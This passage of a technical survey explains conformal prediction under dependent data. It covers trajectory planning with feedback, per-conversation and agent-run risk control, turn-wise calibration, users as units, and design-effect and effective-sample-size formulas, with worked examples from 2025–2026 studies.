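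Replanning at every step helps because the planner uses fresh predictions. Lindemann and colleagues prove that the safety guarantee requires only that the one-step-ahead regions hold throughout the run, provided the planner can always find a feasible plan. Regions for later steps still affect the plan, but an error in them does not matter if the next prediction corrects it. In the experiment with three pedestrians, replanning reduced the average cost, a measure based on speed, from 414 to 367.

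The CARLA planner violated its safety distance in one of 100 test runs. This is encouraging, but the experiment departed from the theorem in two ways. For each number of steps ahead, the planner used the smallest threshold found at any time in the run, and it could relax the safety constraint when no feasible plan existed.

### Overlapping windows are not separate trajectories

Cutting many overlapping trajectories from one recording doesn't solve the shortage. Ten minutes of video at 10 frames a second contain 5,951 overlapping windows of 50 frames. Neighbouring windows share 49 frames, so their largest errors are often the same error. These windows are not exchangeable with a window from a new recording. They also violate the assumption in Lindemann and colleagues' planning study that each trajectory is an independent draw.

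With many recordings, one can pick a random window from each or use hierarchical conformal prediction with the recording as the group. Both methods give a guarantee for a random window of a new recording. Taking the largest error over each recording's windows gives a guarantee for every window of a new recording, but requires larger prediction regions. With only one recording, the windows are overlapping blocks of time and have the same limits as other blocks.

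Three pedestrians at one crossing see the same traffic and avoid each other, so their paths are not three separate units. In their planning experiments, Lindemann and colleagues combine the paths of all the pedestrians in a scene into one joint trajectory and use the largest error among them at each step.

### A planner that changes the trajectories

Trajectories can stop being exchangeable once the system acts on its predictions. Suppose a team records pedestrians around a cautious car, uses the recordings to calibrate prediction regions, and gives those regions to the planner. The car now drives differently, for example by passing closer to people. Pedestrians react to the new driving, so their trajectories no longer come from the distribution that produced the calibration data, and recording more pedestrians around the cautious car would not fix this.

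Lindemann and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the robot's actions do not change the distribution of pedestrian trajectories. They argue that this is approximately true for a car that drives conservatively. In their experiment with three pedestrians, the paths came from a test set generated in advance, so the pedestrians could not react to the robot. The assumption is less of a problem for a monitor that only observes, but it becomes a problem again once an alarm makes the vehicle brake.

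Recalibrating once with the new planner does not solve the problem either, because the new data give new regions, which change the planner again. Two methods from November 2025 address this circular dependence in different ways.

### Recalibrating until the regions settle

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, repeat the calibration until it stops changing the planner:

1. Start with a planner that trusts its predictions and adds no safety margin.
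2. Run the current planner and record a fresh set of trajectories.
3. For each number of steps ahead, from 1 to 10, score a trajectory by its largest prediction error at any time in the run. Set a threshold from these scores in the usual way.
4. Move the planner's safety margins most of the way towards the new thresholds. The partial move prevents large swings.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the margins hardly change.

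The planner is fixed within each round, so the recorded trajectories are exchangeable with new trajectories under the same planner. The guarantee applies to the next deployment only after the margins have settled, because that deployment then uses practically the same planner as the last calibration.

A change in the margins changes the trajectories, which changes the next thresholds. Binny and Dixit prove that if this feedback is weak enough that each round shrinks the change by at least a fixed factor, the margins converge to a single stable value.

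In the simulations used to test the method, vehicles cross a circular area and avoid each other. In each round, one version only recalibrated, while another also retrained the prediction model. Both used four rounds of 250 calibration trajectories, and the comparison method used all 1,000 in a single calibration. Misses are averaged over the ten look-ahead steps, and success means reaching the goal in time without a collision.

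| Setting in Binny and Dixit | Permitted misses | Single calibration: misses, success | Recalibration: misses, success | Recalibration and retraining: misses, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles | 15% | 0.3%, 90.5% | 12.4%, 96.5% | 4.1%, 97.0% |
| Three vehicles | 10% | 40.4%, 88.5% | 11.0%, 87.5% | 7.1%, 97.0% |

The feedback made the single calibration far too cautious with two vehicles and far too optimistic with three, so ignoring the feedback does not reliably err on the safe side. With three vehicles, recalibration alone missed slightly more than the permitted 10%. That excess is within sampling error for 200 test runs, but the margins began to change again when Binny and Dixit continued past the fourth round. They conclude that the point where the margins had settled is unstable in this case.

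The guarantee covers each of the ten look-ahead steps separately, not jointly. This limitation matters less for a planner that replans at every step, because the one-step threshold covers the largest one-step error of the entire run, which is what the safety proof by Lindemann and colleagues requires.

A more practical problem is that 42.5% of the two-vehicle runs in the first round, which had no margin, ended in a collision. That rate is acceptable in a simulator but not on a road.

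### Adding a margin for the next plan

In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) start with a region large enough to be safe and gradually shrink it. Their method gives a guarantee in every round by allowing in advance for how people might react to the next plan.

It uses a bound on how strongly people react. If the car's controls change by at most some amount at every step, no pedestrian's position changes by more than a constant β times that amount. The largest prediction error cannot grow by more than this either. The radius for the next round therefore has to be at least

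calibrated radius + β × change in the plan.

The new plan and the new radius depend on each other, so neither can be computed first. One solution is to search for the smallest radius that satisfies the condition. A quicker one is to bound how much the plan changes when the radius changes, then multiply this by the bound on how much people's positions shift when the plan changes. The product, κ, is the most that people's positions can shift for each metre of change in the radius. If the calibrated radius q is smaller than the current radius r, the next radius is (q + κr)/(1 + κ).

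Suppose the current radius is 2 metres, the calibrated radius is 0.8 metres and κ = 0.25. The next radius is then (0.8 + 0.5)/1.25 = 1.04 metres. This changes the radius by 0.96 metres, so errors can grow by at most 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.24 metres. The new radius covers that growth, because 0.8 + 0.24 = 1.04. Using the calibrated 0.8 metres immediately would leave no allowance for the reaction.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, with 50 steps, a 90% coverage target and 1,000 trajectories per round. Their radius settled near 0.78 metres, and coverage stayed at or above the target. When they recalibrated each round without the allowance, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the radius had settled. The first plan is very cautious, so the car keeps its distance and the pedestrian hardly reacts. The radius calibrated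 under that plan is too small for the next one, which brings the car closer. Calibrating only once, on a pedestrian who did not react to the car, also brought coverage close to zero. These misses are not necessarily collisions, since the pedestrian was moving away from the car.

In a second simulation, a drone flew among five others, with 200 trajectories per round. The radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre while coverage stayed above 90%. This test is less informative because none of the methods caused a collision, even those without an allowance. The other drones had learned to fly among drones that avoid collisions, so they reacted little to changes in the plan. The calibration took a 90% threshold for each of the five drones and used the largest, which guarantees 90% coverage for each drone separately. Guaranteeing it for all five at once would require the score to be the largest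 error over all the drones.

The guarantee depends on knowing a safe starting radius and a valid β. If disturbances neither fade nor grow over time, the β given by the general formula grows with the square of the horizon, so the allowance can become very large for long plans. A team can estimate β from data instead, but the guarantee then depends on the accuracy of that estimate. No moderate β is valid if people react abruptly to small changes, as when a pedestrian decides not to cross because a car has sped up slightly.

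Each round also has a chance of drawing an unrepresentative calibration set, which Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues limit to 5%. Over 20 rounds these chances can add up to 100%, so the guarantee applies to any one round but not to all of them together. Extending it to all 20 rounds with 95% confidence would require a limit of 0.25% per round. With a 90% coverage target, each round would then need at least 300 trajectories under their formula, compared with 150 at the 5% limit.

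## Treating whole conversations, agent runs or users as units

A whole conversation or agent run can be scored as a single case, just like a driving trajectory. But the largest error in any single turn is often the wrong score, because many failures of dialogue systems do not lie in one turn. For example, a chatbot that receives an ambiguous question should ask for clarification before it answers, and whether it has asked enough depends on the whole exchange. *Conf-Gen* (2026) guarantees that, with at least a chosen probability, the question the chatbot finally answers is unambiguous. A language model rates how ambiguous the question still is, and a calibrated threshold on this rating determines when the chatbot stops asking.

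Conformal risk control can handle many such requirements if each conversation has a loss between 0 and 1. The loss might be the share of wrong answers, or it might be 1 if the user received any dangerous advice and 0 otherwise. As with trajectories, dependence between turns doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

### The rule for one loss per conversation

Suppose the system has an adjustable strictness, such as the confidence it needs before it gives an answer. A stricter setting must never raise a conversation's loss, and the strictest setting, at which the system never answers, must have a loss of zero. With n calibration conversations, one chooses the least strict setting that satisfies

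(n/(n+1)) × (mean calibration loss) + 1/(n+1) ≤ α.

To see why this works, suppose we knew the new conversation's loss at every setting. We could then choose the least strict setting at which the average loss over all n+1 conversations is at most α. This choice does not depend on the order of the conversations, so under exchangeability the new conversation has the same expected loss as any other, which is at most α. We do not actually know its loss, so the rule assumes the worst possible value, 1. The resulting setting is at least as strict as the one we would have chosen, so the expected loss is still at most α.

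With 199 conversations and α = 0.1, the calibration losses can total at most 200 × 0.1 − 1 = 19, whether the conversations have five turns or fifty. A 10% target again needs at least nine conversations. With fewer, the system may never answer.

*Multi-Turn Semantic Caching for Low-Cost LLM Serving* (2026), which analyses when a chatbot can reuse stored answers, finds that a long conversation cannot count as more than one unit of evidence without some assumption about how its turns depend on each other. The paper's effective sample size is at most the number of conversations, and equals that number only if all conversations are equally long.

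### An experiment with dialogues as units

*Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) applies the rule to a system that predicts, at certain points in a dialogue, whether a speaker's next emotion will differ from the last one that speaker showed. The system can also decline to predict. The strictness is the minimum confidence required to submit a prediction. A dialogue's loss is the share of its submitted predictions that are wrong, or zero if the system submits none.

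This loss can rise as the setting gets stricter. Suppose a dialogue has a correct prediction with confidence 0.6 and a wrong one with confidence 0.8. At a minimum confidence of 0.5, the system submits both and the loss is 1/2. At 0.7, it submits only the wrong prediction and the loss is 1. At 0.9, it submits neither and the loss is zero. The proof requires a loss that never rises as the setting gets stricter, so Wen and colleagues replace the loss at each setting with the highest loss at that setting or any stricter one. In the example, the replacement is 1 for every minimum confidence up to 0.8 and zero above that. The replacement is never below the real loss, so a bound on it also bounds the real loss, though it makes the method somewhat more cautious.

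One must take the highest value for each dialogue before averaging over dialogues. When Wen and colleagues averaged first, the mean loss exceeded its target in one of 12 configurations.

The 12 configurations combined two collections of dialogues, two models and three targets. DailyDialog has 1,313 test dialogues. MELD, which comes from a television series, has only 68 usable test dialogues between two people. One model is a recurrent neural network, and the other, PsyDyn, builds in psychological ideas about how emotions return to a baseline and spread between speakers. For each configuration, Wen and colleagues divided the test dialogues into calibration and evaluation sets 20 times, and the table gives averages over these splits.

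| Collection and model | Target | Mean loss, all dialogues | Mean loss, dialogues with a submitted prediction | Share of predictions submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog, recurrent network | 10% | 8.6% | 15.4% | 16.9% |
| | 20% | 16.6% | 21.7% | 30.8% |
| | 30% | 24.7% | 27.9% | 47.1% |
| DailyDialog, PsyDyn | 10% | 7.4% | 14.0% | 16.0% |
| | 20% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 38.8% |
| | 30% | 20.3% | 20.6% | 77.3% |
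| MELD, recurrent network | 10% | 7.7% | 57.0% | 2.1% |
| | 20% | 14.1% | 51.1% | 4.2% |
| | 30% | 14.4% | 51.6% | 4.3% |
| MELD, PsyDyn | 10% | 6.0% | 15.0% | 4.9% |
| | 20% | 16.5% | 24.8% | 8.5% |
| | 30% | 25.2% | 31.0% | 11.3% |

The mean loss over all dialogues met the target in all 12 configurations. As with other random re-splits, this checks the implementation but not whether future dialogues are exchangeable with these. The result is also an average over splits, and for PsyDyn on MELD at the 20% target, the loss exceeded the target in half of them.

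The recurrent network's results on MELD are much less reassuring than its mean loss suggests. In dialogues where it submitted predictions, more than half of them were wrong on average. It met the target by submitting no predictions in most dialogues, each of which counts as a loss of zero. At the 10% target, only about one dialogue in seven contained a submitted prediction.

Caution also made the system miss most changes in emotion. Wen and colleagues calibrated a separate threshold for alarms, which are predictions that the emotion will change. On DailyDialog, the recurrent network caught 65.6% of changes before calibration and 6.2%, 16.2% and 26.2% after calibration at the three targets. On MELD, the share fell from 53.0% to between 1.6% and 9.2%.

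### Errors among the answers a user sees

A user who receives an answer usually wants to know how often such answers are wrong, and cases where the system withholds an answer don't affect that rate. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) keeps the two error rates separate when calibrating a language model that solves mathematics problems within a limit on output length. Each unit is one problem with its single attempted solution, so the thousands of tokens in a solution may depend on each other. The system withholds an answer if the solution's least probable tokens are, on average, too improbable.

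With 300 calibration problems and a target of 6.5%, the rule allows at most 18 wrong submissions on the calibration problems. On one set of difficult problems, calibration reduced wrong submissions from 30.3% to 5.8% of all problems, which met the target, but it also reduced correct submissions from 29.3% to 16.7%. About 26% of submitted answers were therefore still wrong (5.8/(5.8 + 16.7)).

One can also bound this second rate, but it takes more data. Chen and Li test ten candidate thresholds and allow a 10% chance of a mistaken certificate overall, or 1% per threshold. To certify an error rate of at most 10%, they need at least 44 submitted calibration answers, even if all are correct. If the true error rate were 10%, the probability of getting 44 correct answers in a row would be 0.9⁴⁴, just under 1%. On the difficult problems, this test produced only three certificates in 72 attempts,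 all for an error rate of at most 30%.

### One score for a whole agent run

An AI agent can fail before it writes its answer, for example by retrieving the wrong document or trusting a faulty tool. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, therefore calibrate on complete runs, from the user's request to the final answer. Their method works as follows:

1. Give every step j of a run a risk score S_j between 0 and 1. For a retrieval step, this could be a checker's estimate that the document does not support an answer.
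2. Combine the step scores into one run score, 1 − (1−S₁)(1−S₂)…(1−S_T).
3. Audit the calibration runs to find out which steps really failed. A run counts as a failure if any step failed.
4. Accept a run if its score is at or below a threshold. Otherwise intervene, for example by retrieving again or asking a person.
5. Set the loss to 1 for an accepted failure and 0 for everything else, and choose the highest threshold that the conformal risk control rule allows.

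Three steps with scores of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 give a run score of 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.32. The guarantee does not require steps to fail independently, even though the formula appears to assume it, because the run score only ranks the runs. A poor ranking leads to more interventions but does not break the guarantee. Long runs tend to score high. Twenty steps with a score of 0.05 each give 0.64, so the method may reject many long runs whose steps all look fairly safe. Opoku and Banahene also suggest a weighted average, which avoids this problem.

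The experiments are harder than the theorem requires, because the test runs come from a changed environment with worse retrieval and often less reliable tools. The full method adapts by giving more weight to calibration runs that resemble the current ones. The table shows accepted failures as a share of all runs after the change, with a target of 8%.

| Experiment | Calibrating on final answers only | Calibrating on runs, without adaptation | Full method |
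|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tool chain | 10.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Simulated retrieval and tool use | 10.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Retrieval from public reading-comprehension data | 31.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Scripted question-answering agent | 12.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Live agent with retrieval and tools | 35.5% | 22.9% | 5.5% |

In the first four experiments, scoring the whole run accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Part of that improvement arises because the evaluation counts retrieval and tool failures that a final-answer score may not reflect. With the live agent, however, the run-level rule without adaptation missed its target by a wide margin because old runs were no longer exchangeable with new ones.

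The full method met the target there by intervening in 86.4% of runs. About 40% of the runs it accepted were failures (5.5% of all runs), compared with about 81% for the final-answer rule. The environment was extremely difficult, with retrieval failing in 91% of tasks, and the agent did not use a commercial language model, so the experiment gives little idea of how often the method would intervene in a good product.

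After such a change, the guarantee is also only approximate. Opoku and Banahene add a margin for how far the current runs have moved from the calibration runs. In a separate test, the median margin was 0.675. Adding this to the 8% target gives an upper bound of about three quarters on the share of runs with accepted failures, although the observed share was 0.3%. Opoku and Banahene present the margin as a warning sign, and it is too large here to give a useful bound.

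### Why calibrated steps do not make a calibrated run

Even if an agent's confidence is calibrated at each step, multiplying the confidences can give the wrong probability that the whole run succeeds. (A confidence is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the steps to which the agent gives 80% confidence succeed.) Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show why with a coin toss. Suppose a run has two steps, and both succeed on heads and fail on tails. A confidence of 1/2 is perfectly calibrated for each step. The product is 1/4, but the run succeeds half the time. If instead step 1 succeeds only on heads and step 2 only on tails, the confidences and their product are unchanged, but the run never succeeds.

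As with per-frame coverage, per-step success rates leave a wide range of possible success rates for a long run. If a run needs all 20 of its steps to succeed and each succeeds 95% of the time, the run succeeds about 36% of the time when step failures are independent. Without independence, the rate can be anywhere from 0% to 95%, depending on how often failures fall in the same runs.

Multiplying the steps' success rates gives the success rate of the whole run if each rate is calculated only from runs in which every earlier step succeeded. But few long runs are free of errors, so there may be little data for the later steps. The calculation also assumes that one failed step makes the whole run fail, which is false for an agent that notices a failed tool call and tries again.

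The coin example depends partly on what "success" means for a step. If step 1 counts as successful only when the run can still succeed afterwards, then a step that reaches its own goal but makes the next one fail counts as a failure, and the second version of the example no longer works. Lin, Lan and colleagues point out that nobody can observe this kind of success while the agent is running. Estimating it is the same problem as estimating whether the run will succeed.

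They also measured the dependence between steps. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, step failures tended to cluster in the same runs for both models tested. Multiplying the step success rates therefore underestimated the chance of success for all but the shortest stretches. In chains of separate questions, they found a small positive correlation in only one of four conditions. The size of the problem seems to depend on how much later steps use the results of earlier ones.

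### The case for calibrating turn by turn

A user deciding whether to believe the latest answer can't wait for a score for the whole conversation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, argue that confidence should be calibrated separately at every turn. They asked language models factual questions and then pushed back with persuasive messages. For Llama 3.1 8B on one set of trivia questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 6.4 percentage points at the first turn and 26.4 at the second. Pooling all turns gave a gap of only 9.4 points, which hid the much larger gap at the second turn.

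The same thing can happen with a trained correction. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to estimate confidence from the language model's internal state. When they trained it on accuracy pooled over turns, the gap was 6.6 points at the first turn and 21.3 at the second. Training it on the accuracy at each turn reduced the gaps to 5.0 and 2.3 points. The experiments used small models and scripted pressure, and the method gives no finite-sample guarantee, but the results are good evidence that an average over turns can mislead.

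Lin, Lan and colleagues found a similar pattern in an agent that answered 300 questions by searching for documents. After recalibration, its estimates of whether the final answer would be correct were off by 2.8 points when pooled over all steps, but by 26.0 points at the worst step number. Estimates about the whole run may therefore still need checking at each step.

Calibrating each turn position separately does not make the turn the unit of exchangeability, because each calibration still takes only one case from each conversation. This is harder for later turns, because some conversations end before reaching them.

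### Conversations that end early

Only conversations that reach turn t can help calibrate the threshold for that turn. Suppose that, of 200 calibration conversations, 40 reach turn 8 and 15 reach turn 12. The smallest error rate with a finite threshold is then 1/201, or 0.5%, at turn 1, 2.4% at turn 8 and 6.3% at turn 12.

The conversations that remain are also a selected group. Suppose 80% of conversations are easy, with a 5% error rate at every turn, and end after two turns. The other 20% are hard, with a 30% error rate at every turn, and continue. The error rate is then 10% at turn 1 and 30% at turn 3, although no conversation has become harder. A threshold set using first turns would be too lenient at the third. Selection can also lower the error rate at later turns, if frustrated users leave and satisfied ones stay. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a conversation continued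 only until the model changed its answer, so the later turns include only conversations in which the model had resisted the earlier pressure.

*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by calibrating each round separately. Its system moderates a discussion among language-model agents that each hold part of the evidence. In every round, a controller proposes a move, such as challenging the leading answer. The move is scored by how much worse it is than the best available move, according to a formula for the state of the discussion. The threshold for a round comes only from calibration discussions that reached that round, and the guarantee applies only to new discussions that also reach it.

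This guarantee covers each round separately, so with ten rounds and 90% coverage in each, every discussion could still contain a miss. The system also replaces proposals that score above the threshold, which can change the rest of the discussion, so later rounds may differ from those in the calibration discussions. Babu and colleagues acknowledge that exchangeability in these later rounds is an extra assumption.

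A related problem arises when a system decides when to stop. *From Debate to Decision* (2026), which studies debates between language models, warns that its guarantee holds for a round chosen in advance, but not for stopping as soon as the result looks good. *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2026) solves this by dividing the permitted error among the turns, much as the older approach to trajectories divides it among time steps. The probability of stopping with a wrong result then stays within the overall limit, whichever turn the system chooses.

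If the stopping rule is fixed before calibration, a simpler solution is to run it on every calibration conversation and score the result at the turn where it stops. Every conversation then contributes one score, whatever its length. For a guarantee at all turns, one can instead take the worst score over the turns each conversation had. Both approaches need calibration records that continue at least until the new rule would stop, because records from a system that stopped earlier don't include what would have happened next.

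Opoku and Banahene also propose an alarm that one can check after every step of a run. Each step gets a number, which is larger when the step's risk is further above the target, and the alarm stops the run when the product of these numbers reaches 1/δ, or 20 for δ = 0.05. The probability of a false alarm is at most δ however often one checks, provided that each number has an expected value of at most 1 given everything earlier in the run. Exchangeable runs do not ensure this, so the alarm again requires an assumption about the steps.

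Selection does no harm when the claim concerns only the selected group. In *Conformal Agent Error Attribution*, Feng, Sui and colleagues (2026) calibrate only on failed runs to find the step at which a run went irrecoverably wrong. Their method returns a stretch of consecutive steps that contains this step with probability at least 1−α. The guarantee holds for a new failed run, so one has to know that the run failed before using the method.

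### When the same people return

Even whole dialogues may be too small a unit in MELD. The same television characters recur across dialogues, so a character whose emotions are hard to predict affects many of them. Wen and colleagues kept whole episodes together when splitting the data, which changed their models' accuracy scores by at most a few points, but they did not test the effect of recurring characters.

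Products with regular users have the same structure. If most future conversations will come from users outside the calibration data, the user is the natural unit. The risk control proof works unchanged if n counts users, and a user's loss can be the average loss over their conversations. Since users may still be active during calibration, this loss needs to cover a fixed window, such as each user's first month.

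Treating users as units again reduces the sample size. Suppose 100 users have had 5,000 conversations in total and α is 5%. With conversations as units, the mean calibration loss may be up to 4.98%. With users as units, the limit is 4.05%.

The same choice arises in online experiments. A company testing a new chatbot often assigns each user at random to the old or the new version, then compares the share of conversations that went well. It randomises users but analyses conversations. Suppose each user has ten conversations that either all go well or all go badly. Treating the conversations as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. With a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the company would then find a statistically significant difference between two identical versions more than half the time. Clustered standard errors correct this by allowing for dependence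 between conversations from the same user.

Randomising by conversation instead would still leave a problem, because the same person would use both versions and could carry habits from one to the other. For calibration data, the choice is the same as with scenes. Splitting conversations at random mostly measures performance for known users, and measuring it for new users requires splitting by user.

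### A new user or a known one

A guarantee for a new user averages over everyone who might sign up. Suppose the system fails in 2% of conversations with 90% of users and in 40% of conversations with the other 10%. The failure rate for a new user is then 5.8% on average. An existing user in that 10% still faces a 40% failure rate in the next conversation, and the guarantee for new users does not limit that rate.

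A guarantee for a particular user could come from that user's own history. A 95% target then requires at least 19 earlier conversations that have known outcomes and are exchangeable with the next one. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that users adapt to earlier responses and that model updates may change the responses, so exchangeability is doubtful. The generalised hierarchical method can combine a short history with data from other users, but it assumes that a user's conversations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, which adaptation also violates.

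A third option is to calibrate by position, as one can with turns, using other users' tenth conversations to calibrate for a new user's tenth. This allows users to adapt over time, provided new users adapt in the same way as those in the calibration data. The guarantee averages only over users who reach a tenth conversation, so it excludes those who quit earlier, possibly because the system kept giving them bad results.

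## How much information dependent observations carry

Whichever unit it chooses, a team with 5,000 frames from 100 scenes needs to know how many independent frames would carry the same information. An old formula from survey statistics gives an answer, usually between 100 and 5,000. The formula also applies to conformal thresholds with the right correlation, but it measures precision and does not provide a guarantee.

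### The design effect

Suppose we estimate a detector's average error from b scenes of m frames each, or n = bm frames in all. Each frame's error has variance σ². Errors from different scenes are independent, and any two errors from the same scene have correlation ρ.

The sum of one scene's errors has variance mσ² + m(m−1)ρσ², because the m frames contribute a variance each and the m(m−1) ordered pairs of frames contribute a covariance of ρσ² each. For b independent scenes, the variance of the total is b times as large. The average is the total divided by n, which divides the variance by n², so

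variance of the average = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m−1)ρ].

If the frames were independent, the variance would be σ²/n. The expression in square brackets is the *design effect*, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance. Dividing n by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent frames that would give the same variance.

For 100 scenes of 50 frames with ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8 and the effective sample size is 5,000/10.8, or about 463. The effective sample size would be 5,000 with ρ = 0 and 100 with ρ = 1.

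Labelling more frames from the same scenes soon adds little information. With ρ = 0.2, the 100 scenes carry as much information as 431 independent frames when 25 frames are labelled per scene, 481 when 100 are labelled, and never more than 100/0.2 = 500. Spreading the original 5,000 frames over 200 scenes instead of 100 raises the effective size from 463 to 862.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) gives a similar example for a text classifier with 90% accuracy and a correlation of 0.1 between texts by the same person. With 400 labelled texts, the 95% confidence interval is ±4.3 percentage points if 40 people wrote ten texts each, but ±9.3 points if eight people wrote 50 each.

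### How strong the correlation is in practice

Measured correlations vary too much for any standard value to be a safe assumption. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The correlation between questions on the same rule averages 0.90 across 30 language models, so 45 questions carry about as much information as 1.1 independent ones. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four models answered 120 prompts five times each. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.26, so the 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones.

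Other groupings hardly matter. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found a median correlation of only 0.03 between tasks from the same repository in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. Chatbot Arena collects people's votes on which of two models gave the better answer. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that grouping these votes by prompt left the standard errors practically unchanged, because few prompts recur.

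The correlation can also vary between measurements on the same data. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, analysed 11,639 pairs of turns from 202 conversations between people and language models. The effective sample size ranged from 435 for running totals, which carry over everything from earlier turns, to 10,394 for a measure of how much the text changes from one turn to the next.

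Schessl calculated these figures with a formula for dependence that fades with time, n(1−r)/(1+r), where r is the correlation between neighbouring turns within a conversation. r misses effects that last for a whole conversation, just as the correlation between blocks of a single drive misses effects that last for the whole drive. If such effects exist, even 10,394 is too high. Schessl therefore also resampled whole conversations, which allows for both kinds of dependence. Of 81 associations that looked significant when the turns were pooled, 34 (42%) were no longer significant after the two corrections.

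Because we rarely know ρ precisely, *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) suggests the simpler rule of treating the number of groups as the main sample size for claims about new subjects. This is usually safe if the groups are independent of each other, but it can waste a lot of information, as it would by counting the 500 programming tasks as 12.

Part of the correlation may also come from known differences that one can balance in advance. Qiu illustrates this with MATH-500, a collection of 500 math problems. When each sample took its problems from only 12 of the 35 combinations of subject and difficulty, ordinary 95% intervals covered the true score 58% of the time. When every sample had the same mix of subjects and difficulties, they covered it 99% of the time. Similarly, if night driving explains most of the correlation within scenes, fixing the share of night scenes removes most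 of the extra variance.

### The correlation that matters for a threshold

A conformal threshold is not an average of scores, so the correlation between scores is the wrong input for the design effect. Noonan shows that the relevant question is whether two observations from the same group tend to fall on the same side of the threshold. Let δ(p) be the probability that both score at or below the true p-quantile, such as the 90th percentile. The *threshold-indicator correlation* is

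ρ_I(p) = (δ(p) − p²) / (p(1−p)).

This is the ordinary correlation between two variables, one for each observation, that equal 1 if the observation is at or below the quantile and 0 if it is above. For independent observations δ(p) = p², so the correlation is 0. If both observations always fall on the same side, δ(p) = p and the correlation is 1.

With many independent groups of size m, the calibration-conditional coverage at target p has a variance of approximately

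(p(1−p)/n) × [1 + (m−1)ρ_I(p)].

As in the derivation of the Beta distribution, coverage is the k-th smallest of the scores' n percentiles. It is therefore at or below a level t exactly when at least k of the percentiles are at or below t, so the proof works with this count instead of the threshold.

The number of percentiles at or below t is a sum of independent group counts, so it is approximately normal when there are many groups. Its variance follows from the same calculation as for the average, with ρ_I in place of ρ. Translating the count back into coverage gives the formula. The proof also works for groups with a more complicated structure, such as frames that resemble each other more when closer in time, if ρ_I is averaged over all pairs in a group. Noonan has verified the theorem in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

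Grouping can raise the variance even when scores are uncorrelated. For example, suppose a group's two scores depend on a number U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a fair coin toss. If the coin lands heads, both scores are U, and if it lands tails, they are U and 1−U. The correlation is +1 for heads and −1 for tails, which averages to zero.

The 90th percentile of the scores is 0.9. With heads, both scores are at or below it with probability 0.9. With tails, this requires U to be between 0.1 and 0.9, which has probability 0.8. So δ = 0.85, ρ_I = (0.85 − 0.81)/0.09 = 4/9 and the design effect is 1 + 4/9. The variance of coverage is 44% higher than with independent scores, even though the scores are uncorrelated, because when one score is above 0.9, the other is too with probability 1/2 instead of 1/10.

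Using the correlation between scores can also understate how much information the data carry. For normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.2, the correlation between threshold indicators at the 90th percentile is only about 0.08. If the 0.2 in the example with 100 scenes is the correlation between such scores, the 5,000 frames carry as much information for setting a 90% threshold as about 1,020 independent frames. The figure of 463 is correct only if 0.2 is the correlation between the threshold indicators.

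For normal scores, ρ_I falls further at stricter targets, so the effective size rises. With 50 groups of four and a score correlation of 0.6, it is 102 at a 90% target and 130 at 99%. Even so, coverage varies more relative to the permitted miss rate at the stricter target. Its standard deviation is 3.0 percentage points at the 90% target, about a third of the permitted 10% misses, and 0.87 points at the 99% target, nearly as large as the permitted 1%.

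The correlation does not always fall as the target gets stricter. If two frames of a scene are identical with some probability and independent otherwise, ρ_I equals that probability at every target. The correlation would also stay high at strict targets for a detector whose largest errors all come from scenes that are foggy throughout.

### Groups of unequal size

When groups differ in size, large ones contribute more pairs of dependent observations. Noonan shows that the formula should then use Σm²/Σm in place of m, with sums over all groups. This is the expected size of the group containing a randomly chosen observation. For eight scenes with 10 frames each and one with 50, it is 3,300/130, or 25.4, while the plain average is 14.4. With ρ_I = 0.2, the 130 frames carry about as much information as 22 independent ones, whereas using the plain average would give 35.

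Noonan tested the formula on the news corpus of 14,041 sentences by making 4,000 draws of whole documents, each with roughly 67 documents and about 1,000 sentences. Each draw gave one threshold, and the variance of coverage across the draws gives the measured effective size.

| Target | Threshold-indicator correlation | Predicted effective size | Measured effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.135 | 217 | 217 |
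| 80% | 0.083 | 311 | 326 |
| 90% | 0.037 | 497 | 485 |
| 95% | 0.027 | 575 | 621 |

The effective sample size of the same 1,000 sentences is almost three times as large for a threshold at the 95th percentile as for one at the median, so a team has to calculate it separately for each target.

The predictions are accurate, but they depend on how one estimates the correlation. Noonan estimated it from how much the number of sentences at or below the threshold varied between documents. At the 95% target, this gave a correlation of 0.027. Analysis of variance, another standard method, gave 0.050, which would have led to a predicted effective size of 428, 31% too low.

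The formula worked less well for the 25,028 partial solutions to 500 reasoning questions. At a target of about 89%, ρ_I is 0.495 and the size-weighted average is 61.3 partial solutions per question. The formula therefore gives a design effect of 30.8 and an effective size of 812. Noonan also used a *cluster bootstrap*, which draws whole questions at random with replacement, recalculates the threshold each time and measures how much coverage varies. This gave an effective size of about 1,300.

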